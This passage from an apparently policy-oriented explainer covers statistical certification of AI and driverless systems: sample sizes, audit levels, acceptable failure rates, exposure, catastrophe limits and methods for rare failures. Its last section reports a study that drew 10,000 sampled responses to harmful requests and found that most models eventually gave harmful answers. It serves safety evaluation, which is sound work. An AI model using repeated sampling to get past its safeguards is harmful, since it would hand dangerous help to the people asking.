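Levy and Perl give the example of an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the sample size it requires. With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, the Hoeffding formula gives a sample size of 4.605 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The table compares this formula with a simple count of failures.

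| Acceptable failure rate | Samples needed under Hoeffding, 99% confidence | Failure-free trials under the binomial formula, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 44 |
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| One in a billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 4.6 × 10⁹ |

At a million images a second, the binomial test for an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion would take about 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test about 73,000 years. Each image in the Hoeffding sample would also need its own set of altered copies. The Hoeffding test needs more samples because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where results vary most. It doesn't account for the much smaller variation when failures are rare. Making the margin ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many samples, and the margin has to be below the acceptable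 rate even if the sample average is zero.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are conservative and that some sufficiently safe systems might fail as a result. At the rate they use as an example, one in a billion, no system could pass in practice. Other methods can do better at low rates.

The method also leaves out some failures, because gRoMA applies RoMA only to images that the system already classifies correctly. If the system misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in unaltered images, those misses do not enter the average. RoMA also excludes malicious attacks, because its developers modelled it on aviation standards that treat failures as random. The aviation limit of one in a billion is per hour of operation, while the tools calculate a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a limit per image could be up to 108,000 times as lenient as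 the same limit per hour.

One part of the proposal would be useful with other statistical methods too. Levy and Perl divide the acceptable failure rate among different conditions, weighting each by how common it is:

ω₁p₁ + ω₂p₂ + ω₃p₃ ≤ acceptable rate

Each ω is the share of operating time in which a condition is present, and each p is the failure rate under that condition. Suppose sensor noise is always present, glare is present 10 per cent of the time, and the lens is scratched 1 per cent of the time. If the limit on the total failure rate is one in a billion, the authority could allow failure rates of 0.5, 2.5 and 25 in a billion respectively. For a language model, the authority would need to know how common each kind of request is, which is harder to measure than glare and can change quickly.

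The braking example includes no test results, and no system has received a certificate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and say full validation would require testing a real deployed system.

### Audits that grade confidence

Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much confidence they justify. The costs are rough estimates that they describe as highly uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
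|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
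| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible.

A high level does not mean that a model is safe, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels also do not show how often a model fails. In one of the paper's examples, a three-week evaluation finds no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers cannot work out a failure rate from this finding without knowing how many attempts the auditors made. If the auditors made 300 independent attempts and the system helped in none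 of them, they could also report that its failure rate on attempts of that kind was below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

An audit can check things that trials alone cannot. At the second level, the auditors verify that the model they test is the one the company deploys, repeat some of the company's own evaluations, and look for signs that it published only the favourable results. These checks help catch a company that repeats a test until it passes. An auditor who published a confidence bound along with the level would give readers both the result and a reason to trust it.

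Under this proposal, auditors would issue reports but could not block a release. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

### Proposals for compulsory outside testing

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for AI legislation in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

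None of these measures sets a pass rule. A duty to accept outside testing does not specify which results would keep a model off the market, and a power to block risky training still needs a definition of "risky". The waiting period limits the speed of development but sets no limit on how often a model may fail. An agency could add a pass rule later, as NHTSA did when it wrote detailed braking tests under its general power to set safety standards.

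### The argument over approval before release

*Certified Safe* bases its case for approval partly on the history of drug regulation. In 1937, an American company released a liquid medicine, mainly for children with strep throat, after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI is in a similar position, because developers decide which tests to run and competition encourages them to cut corners. It also argues that approval is practical, because few companies can afford to train such models and they all develop them in broadly the same way. Levy and Perl add that a certificate makes the developer responsible for demonstrating safety, instead of leaving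 the problem to users who lack the technical means to assess the system.

Cost is one of the main objections to certification. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not from the regulator's decision. The largest developers could probably afford them. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so a second-level audit at $1 million would add less than 1 per cent. This excludes revenue a company loses while waiting for approval. For a small firm that spends $50,000 adapting an existing model, the same audit would cost 20 times as much as the adaptation.

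One objection is that approval would entrench large firms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Carpenter and Ezell's analysis gives this concern some support. They suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large firms, because a regulator can observe them and they can afford compliance departments. A computation threshold would exempt many small developers, but *Certified Safe* lists the threshold as one of its main challenges because computation may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

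Some libertarian critics argue that lawsuits, professional duties and self-regulation can deal with the harms. Carpenter and Ezell reply that in many fields these already exist alongside approval. This shows that approval is compatible with these measures, but not that it adds enough safety to justify its cost. Carpenter and Ezell explicitly take no position on whether it does, even for drugs.

Supporters of certification worry about false assurance. Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring extensive documentation without any testable standard of quality, which they said would create a "false illusion of trust". A statistical pass rule would provide such a standard, but Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They add that a certificate means little unless the public can see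 and challenge the failure rate behind it. They call for public deliberation on acceptable rates for high-risk AI, and say that no major jurisdiction has done this.

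## Choosing an acceptable failure rate

An authority can use the binomial formula to calculate how many trials it needs to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or of one in a million, but not to decide which rate is acceptable. Regulators have generally set the acceptable rate in one of three ways: by what current technology can achieve, by comparison with a human or an existing product, or by an absolute limit on harm.

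### Technology, comparison and absolute limits

NHTSA based its braking standard on what technology could achieve. It required cars to avoid all contact because one car on sale nearly did so and others were improving. This approach avoids demanding the impossible, but the regulator has to forecast how fast the technology will improve. NHTSA proposed a two-year delay after progress was slower than it expected. Even with the best available brakes, many people might still die.

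British safety law has a version of this approach that takes cost into account. A company must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means lowering it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the idea to a 1974 act and reports that critics find it vague.

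FDA reviews most moderate-risk devices by comparing them with devices already on the market. A company that shows its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one does not have to say how often either fails. This is practical, but any weakness in the older device carries over to the new one.

FAA guidance issued in 1988 set an absolute limit for American aviation. The probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Bounding the Black Box* describes how aircraft engineers apply this limit to individual critical functions, such as flight control. If an aircraft had 100 such functions and each only just met the limit, the combined rate would be one in ten million per flight-hour.

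The British nuclear regulator combines an absolute limit with a requirement to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must meet the ALARP requirement.

Many absolute limits began as comparisons. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators had looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and that the American nuclear regulator had compared nuclear power with coal. Most regulators seem simply to have copied other industries or countries. Maritime regulators carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but they took their benefit-to-risk ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. These limits are absolute because they stay the same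 when the original comparator gets safer.

### The EU figure for driverless vehicles

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the type approval of driverless vehicles in the European Union. A footnote in the text on EUR-Lex gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, which "could be considered". This figure is not an absolute limit, and the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

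The clause containing the footnote requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria. Where the information is available, the manufacturer must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The regulation therefore combines the comparison and technology approaches. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules in March 2026 but left the footnote unchanged.

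According to guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, the figure comes from aggregated data on EU road accidents. The data cover all drivers, including those who drive drunk or much too fast, so the figure is higher than the rate for careful drivers. Suppose such people account for 10 per cent of driving hours and 40 per cent of deaths. Careful drivers would then account for 90 per cent of hours and 60 per cent of deaths, so their rate would be two-thirds of the average. Basing the limit on careful drivers would lower it from 10 to about 6.7 deaths per 100 million hours.

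The choice of data can matter even more. In comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council objected that a manufacturer could lower safety by using decades-old national data on a mixture of vehicles for automated parking (ETSC). A car that parks itself at no more than 30 km/h should kill far fewer people per hour than traffic on a main road. One remedy is to calculate separate reference levels for different services, as the French transport ministry's DGITM (2022) did from national accident records.

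### What the UN and Chinese rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted global rules for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The same forum had approved a rule for emergency brakes that counts failed runs, but Japan's representative told it in March that the drafts of the new rules relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on other evidence (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026).

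The main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk, with support for each claim. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and must monitor and report on its vehicles in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, found requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" but no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

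A comparison with a human driver can still produce a definite test. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021 and covers automated driving on motorways, includes two models of how a driver reacts. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models distinguish preventable crashes, which the system must avoid, from unpreventable ones. The new rules are less specific. A proposed text for GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no method would be preferred. Two manufacturers could then choose different comparators, and the authority would have to judge whether each choice was reasonable.

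China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive but can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which can reach a safe stop without anyone taking over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person does not take over, a Level 3 system must be able to change lanes and must try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

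IGARR's *China* (March 2026) predates the standard's official publication. It describes conformity tests along with an assessment of the safety case and maintenance requirements. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* calls the standard a legally binding safety floor. None of these summaries mentions a numerical limit on risk.

### Exposure

A failure rate means little without the number of times people use the product. The expected number of failures is:

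expected failures = failure rate × number of uses

Suppose a device fails once in a million uses. A person who uses it ten times a day can expect a failure about once every 274 years. If a million people use it that often, they will have about ten failures a day in total. A language model with the same failure rate that answers a billion requests a day will fail about 1,000 times a day. To fail only once a year, the model would need a failure rate of about one in 365 billion.

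At the EU's indicative rate for driverless vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, the number of deaths depends on the size of the fleet. Under a scheme for small series, manufacturers may register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each run for ten hours a day, they accumulate about 5.5 million hours a year, which would mean roughly one death every two years. A million such vehicles would cause about 365 deaths a year. That might still be an improvement if they replaced vehicles with a higher death rate. In March 2026, the Commission provided for lifting the limit on numbers, but only for automated parking.

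An authority also has to decide which uses to count. If one in 100,000 of the model's billion daily requests asks for help with a biological weapon, that is 10,000 requests a day. If the model complies with 1 per cent of them, it gives 100 harmful answers a day. The developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 1 per cent, counting only dangerous requests, or one in ten million, counting all requests. The second figure would fall if people sent more harmless requests, even though the number of harmful answers would stay the same.

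The total risk an authority accepts also depends on how many harms have their own limit. For rocket launches, American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, slightly more than the sum of the old ones. If an authority set the same limit for each of 50 ways an AI model could cause deaths, it would be accepting a total risk of up to 50 times that limit.

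### Severity and catastrophes

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its harm and add up the results:

expected harm per use = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Suppose a system makes an error that costs the user $50 once in 1,000 uses, and one that causes a $500,000 injury once in ten million uses. Each contributes five cents of expected harm per use. To hold both kinds of error to this level, an authority would have to limit the serious error to one ten-thousandth of the rate it allows for the minor one. FDA's rule for glucose sensors follows the same general principle, tolerating many small errors and very few large ones.

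Expected harm is a poorer guide to catastrophes. An activity that kills one person every year and one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people both have an expected toll of one death a year. Over 50 years, the first kills 50 people, while the second has about a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing at least 1,000. A society might reasonably treat the two differently, since it may be able to absorb 50 separate deaths much more easily than 1,000 at once.

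Software can concentrate harm in this way because every copy may share the same flaw. Suppose each of a million cars has an independent one-in-a-million chance of brake failure each day. On average, one car fails per day. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that a faulty update disables every car's brakes at once, the average is the same, but all million cars fail together about once every 2,700 years.

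Regulators often deal with such cases by setting separate limits for accidents of different sizes. They can draw these limits on an F/N diagram, which plots the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N). Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the acceptable frequencies in the survey they cite ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference between regulators in different fields and countries.

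Averages can also make a catastrophic gamble look attractive. If releasing a model would save 20,000 lives through better medicine but carried a one in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people, the expected result would be a gain of 10,000 lives. Many people would still refuse to release it. The expected result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and a chance of one in 100 would turn the gain into a loss of 80,000 lives. An authority can guard against such gambles by capping the probability of a catastrophe whatever the expected benefits, but it still could not measure that probability.

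### Thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three kinds of threshold for frontier models. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is an ability that requires extra safeguards, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, it might specify how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

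They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. The link between the two is a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm. Suppose an authority will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack. It assumes that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for this purpose. Let u be the increase in each person's chance of success if the model helps, and s the share of them who get past its safeguards. When the numbers are small, the added risk is approximately:

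20 × s × u

Without safeguards, s is 1, and the model exceeds the limit once u is greater than five in a million. No study with volunteers could detect such a small increase, so a developer would have to base its capability threshold on something easier to observe, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step. If the model increases the chance of success by one percentage point, the safeguards have to stop all but one in 2,000 of these people.

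In a case like this, the model adds to an existing danger, so the comparison needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market and those that competitors are expected to release. If it does, each company could justify a dangerous model by pointing out that its rivals will soon have one too.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base those thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all chosen capabilities, and that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds", but defined them by what a model could do. The three companies' frameworks still centre on lists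 of dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act requires codes of practice to consider the severity and probability of risks, but the EU's code leaves developers to set their own criteria for accepting those risks.

| Rule or policy | What it limits | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulation | Death of a member of the public | Over one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable |
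| EU driverless vehicle rules | Unreasonable risk compared with similar services | One death in ten million hours, as an indication |
| UN automated driving rules | Unreasonable risk; performance below that of a competent driver | None in the January 2026 draft |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Unsafe automated driving | None in published summaries |
| EU code of practice for AI | Systemic risk, by criteria the developer sets | None |
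| AI developers' frameworks in 2024 | Dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards | None |

### Whether to state a number

Supporters of an explicit number argue that a company releasing a model already accepts some increase in the risk of an attack, whether or not it calculates how much. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit, and Levy and Perl also want a public authority to do it. If the authority sets the limit in advance, a company cannot estimate its own risk first and then decide that this level is acceptable. Measuring different risks on a common scale would also show whether a company was spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one.

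The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, so estimates depend on risk models and expert judgement. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know most about their systems, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. If one expert puts the risk at one in 100,000 and another at one in 100, the model passes a limit of one in 10,000 on the first estimate and fails it on the second. However precise the limit looks, the decision depends on which expert the authority believes. A company could also choose assumptions that give a low estimate, which would then have what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility".

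They accept much of this objection and would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. For instance, if an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify the regulator or run further tests. To make manipulation harder, the company could ask different assessors to estimate separate stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that none of them would judge the final result.

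Even where data are plentiful, regulators may avoid a binding number. Countries have decades of road accident records, yet the EU made its figure indicative and the UN forum chose the safety case. Using test driving alone to demonstrate a rate of one death in ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without a death. Authorities can at least count road deaths after approval and compare them with the target, but for an AI catastrophe such a check would come too late.

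An authority can respond by setting the binding limit on a measurable precursor, an event that must happen before the harm can. The JRC accepts a similar method for driverless vehicles. If a vehicle hits a pedestrian only when two independent sensors both miss the person, and each misses one person in 10,000, both will miss one in 100 million. The manufacturer can test each sensor with about 30,000 trials. But if fog blinds both sensors at once, they are no longer independent, and the calculation greatly underestimates the risk.

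In the biological weapons example, the precursor is getting past the safeguards. About 6,000 trials without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one attempt in 2,000 gets past them, provided that the trials resemble what the attackers would do. Testers can run that many, but the limit of one in 2,000 rests on guesses that 20 people a year would try and that the model would raise their chances by one percentage point. If 200 people tried and the model raised their chances by ten points, the limit would have to be one in 200,000 and the test would need about 600,000 trials.

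The case for stating the number is therefore stronger if the authority publishes the acceptable risk, the assumptions and the limit on the precursor separately. Critics can then challenge the estimate of 20 attackers without disputing how much risk is acceptable, and the authority can tighten the limit on the precursor if the estimate turns out too low.

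## Failures too rare to count

A tester could run the 600,000 trials in the last example on a language model, but no carmaker can drive 30 million test hours before it sells its first driverless car. The acceptable rate for the most serious failures is often so low that a tester would expect to see none. Engineers have looked for other evidence to supplement the trials, and each method they have found replaces some trials with an assumption.

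### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the zero-failure formula gives:

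n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If a fleet has x deaths, chance alone makes that count vary by about √x, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends above and below the estimated rate by a fraction 1.96/√x of it. Reducing that margin to 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

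| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show without any failures that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

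*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection applies to RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a 20 per cent improvement, but not to the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial formula. However, a fleet that drove 5 billion miles would have about 43 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonable.

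Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, about as far as the first calculation requires. The American death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. At that rate, the required distance would be 250 million miles with no deaths, about 395 million with one, and about 525 million with two.

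Waymo does not claim to have met this standard. It says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths as a separate category. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. If the latest version had driven 27 million of those miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 11 per 100 million miles, nine times the national average. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles between them would leave too few for a firm conclusion about any one version. It relies on a separate safety review to decide whether each new version is ready.

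For more common outcomes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles and found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Kalra and Paddock had expected that driving could establish crash and injury rates long before a death rate.

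### Software that must almost never fail

In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical software needs. For the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. If the software failed and the developer fixed it, testing would have to start again from zero.

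A Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how little a clean record can promise. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another s hours without one is:

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need 19,000 failure-free hours. A long failure-free record can therefore give little assurance about a much longer period of operation.

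Strigini has since defended RAND's calculation on the same grounds. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Strigini's view that RAND's conclusion is right if accident-free distance is the only evidence of safety. The methods that follow all use other evidence as well.

### Prior evidence

One option is to use what engineers knew before the test as evidence. The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues applies its conservative Bayesian method to RAND's problem. The assessor states an engineering goal for the system's failure rate, ε (epsilon), and a prior confidence, θ (theta), that the rate is no higher than ε. The method then uses the prior that fits this statement but is least favourable to the claim that the failure rate is below the limit, p.

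If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest on a rate just above the limit. A system at that second rate breaks the limit but has the best chance of any such system of getting through the test. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the system is within the limit after n miles without a failure are:

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

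A probability of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Setting the expression equal to 19 and solving for n gives, for small rates:

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 10 per cent confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 476 million miles without a death, far more than RAND's 275 million. One who is 50 per cent confident needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who is 90 per cent confident needs only 69 million. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident needs no test miles, because they are already confident enough to accept the conclusion.

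The saving therefore depends on whether the evidence justifies the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple back-up system to bring it to a safe stop. If that system does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The case is harder to make for a language model, because its safeguards are often learned too. The method also requires many more miles when the claimed death rate is close to the goal. To show a rate only 10 per cent above the goal, the assessor with 90 per cent confidence would need about 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion under the ordinary formula.

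### Making rare events common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate the probability of a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for the change. The tester draws cases from an altered distribution, q, instead of the real one, p. Each failure then counts not as one but as the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

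Here h(x) is 1 if case x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate equals the true rate on average, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 lane changes. A simulator makes this happen in half of its runs, so each of these runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 runs there are about 250 close cut-ins, and the system crashes in 50 of them. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 500, or two crashes in 100,000 lane changes, with a standard error of about 13 per cent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.8 million runs for the same precision.

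The method can fail badly if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the same system also crashes in one ordinary lane change in 10,000, perhaps because it misreads a road marking. The other 250 runs have about a 98 per cent chance of missing this. If they do, the estimate stays at two in 100,000, although the true rate is 12 in 100,000. The tester couldn't detect the error from the results, because the standard error reflects only the failures that turned up.

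### Scenario-based testing

Carmakers largely prefer to test difficult scenarios on tracks or in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that this approach has no established rule for when to stop testing. Testers may stop after covering a given share of the possible combinations of speed, weather and other conditions, but that share does not translate into a probability of crashing.

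To get such a probability, testers would have to weight the failure rate in each class of scenario by its share of use, as Levy and Perl do for conditions such as glare. Suppose an authority allows two failures in a million drives, split equally between two classes. If the hazardous class makes up one drive in 10,000, its failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent, and 299 trials without a failure would establish that limit at 95 per cent confidence. But the ordinary class makes up nearly all driving, so its failure rate would have to be below one in a million, which would take three million trials without a failure to establish. Testing the hazards alone is enough only if the authority has other grounds to believe that ordinary driving is almost free of failures.

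If the shares are known, testers could stop once an upper bound on the weighted total falls below the acceptable rate. But for most products the shares are uncertain, and they can change when a city builds new roads or a company enters a new market.

Scenario-based testing can also be worse than random driving at finding faults. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 trials equally among 100 classes of situation, and a fault affects a tenth of the situations in one class. The ten trials of that class have a 65 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the class makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, 1,000 random drives would have only about a 10 per cent chance. If it makes up 20 per cent, random drives would almost certainly find the fault, while the scenario tests would still miss it about one time in three. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of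 faults were so rare that each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, so correcting many such faults may hardly improve safety.

Most scenario tests use simulation, which adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking that a simulator's failure rate is within a set tolerance of the rate in real tests. In their worked example, 17 of 500 road tests produce a near miss, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The tester improves the simulator until it passes this check, then runs it 50,000 times. The final 90 per cent interval for the real rate is 0.7 to 5 per cent. The 500 road tests alone would have given a narrower interval, about 2.1 to 4.7 per cent, because the extra runs don't reduce the tolerance. To help with a failure rate of one in a million, a simulator would need a tolerance smaller than that, and checking it could take millions of real tests.

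### Near misses and other precursors

A tester can also estimate the rate of a rare event by counting a more frequent one. According to figures in *Driving to Safety*, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, a tester could estimate their death rate by dividing their crash rate by 174, and would need only a few million miles of driving.

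The Waymo results suggest that such ratios do not carry over reliably. Waymo's cars had 18 injury-causing crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers. If the human ratio of serious to minor crashes had held, they would also have had 18 serious crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers, but they had only five. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a system that avoids minor collisions yet occasionally fails at high speed.

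Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the automation, are an even less reliable precursor. Zhao and colleagues (2020) used 51 months of Waymo data to forecast how often disengagements would occur, but warned against treating them as a measure of safety. A company that wants a better figure can tell its drivers to intervene less. As the automation improves, drivers may also come to trust it and fail to intervene when they should.

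### Releasing a product in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that even with better methods, some uncertainty would remain when driverless cars went on sale. They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share liability. They also recommended rules that regulators would review and revise on a schedule as evidence came in.

The rule of three shows how fast a release can safely grow. After n uses without a failure, the next m uses could produce an average of up to 3m/n failures. A developer that allows another 30,000 uses after 3,000 without a failure could therefore see an average of up to 30 failures. To keep that limit at 0.3, it could add only 300 uses. If each stage added 10 per cent to the total, it would take 73 stages to get from 3,000 uses to three million.

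Staged release produces evidence from real use, which no laboratory can fully match. It works only if early users resemble later ones, people notice failures before the next stage begins, and the product does not change in between. Society must also be able to tolerate the failures that staged release is meant to reveal, which rules it out for catastrophes. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early release might help driverless cars match human drivers sooner, and so save more lives overall, but a crash by an immature system could cause a public backlash.

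### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without special wording to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they first generated one response by always choosing the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. An automated judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

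| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

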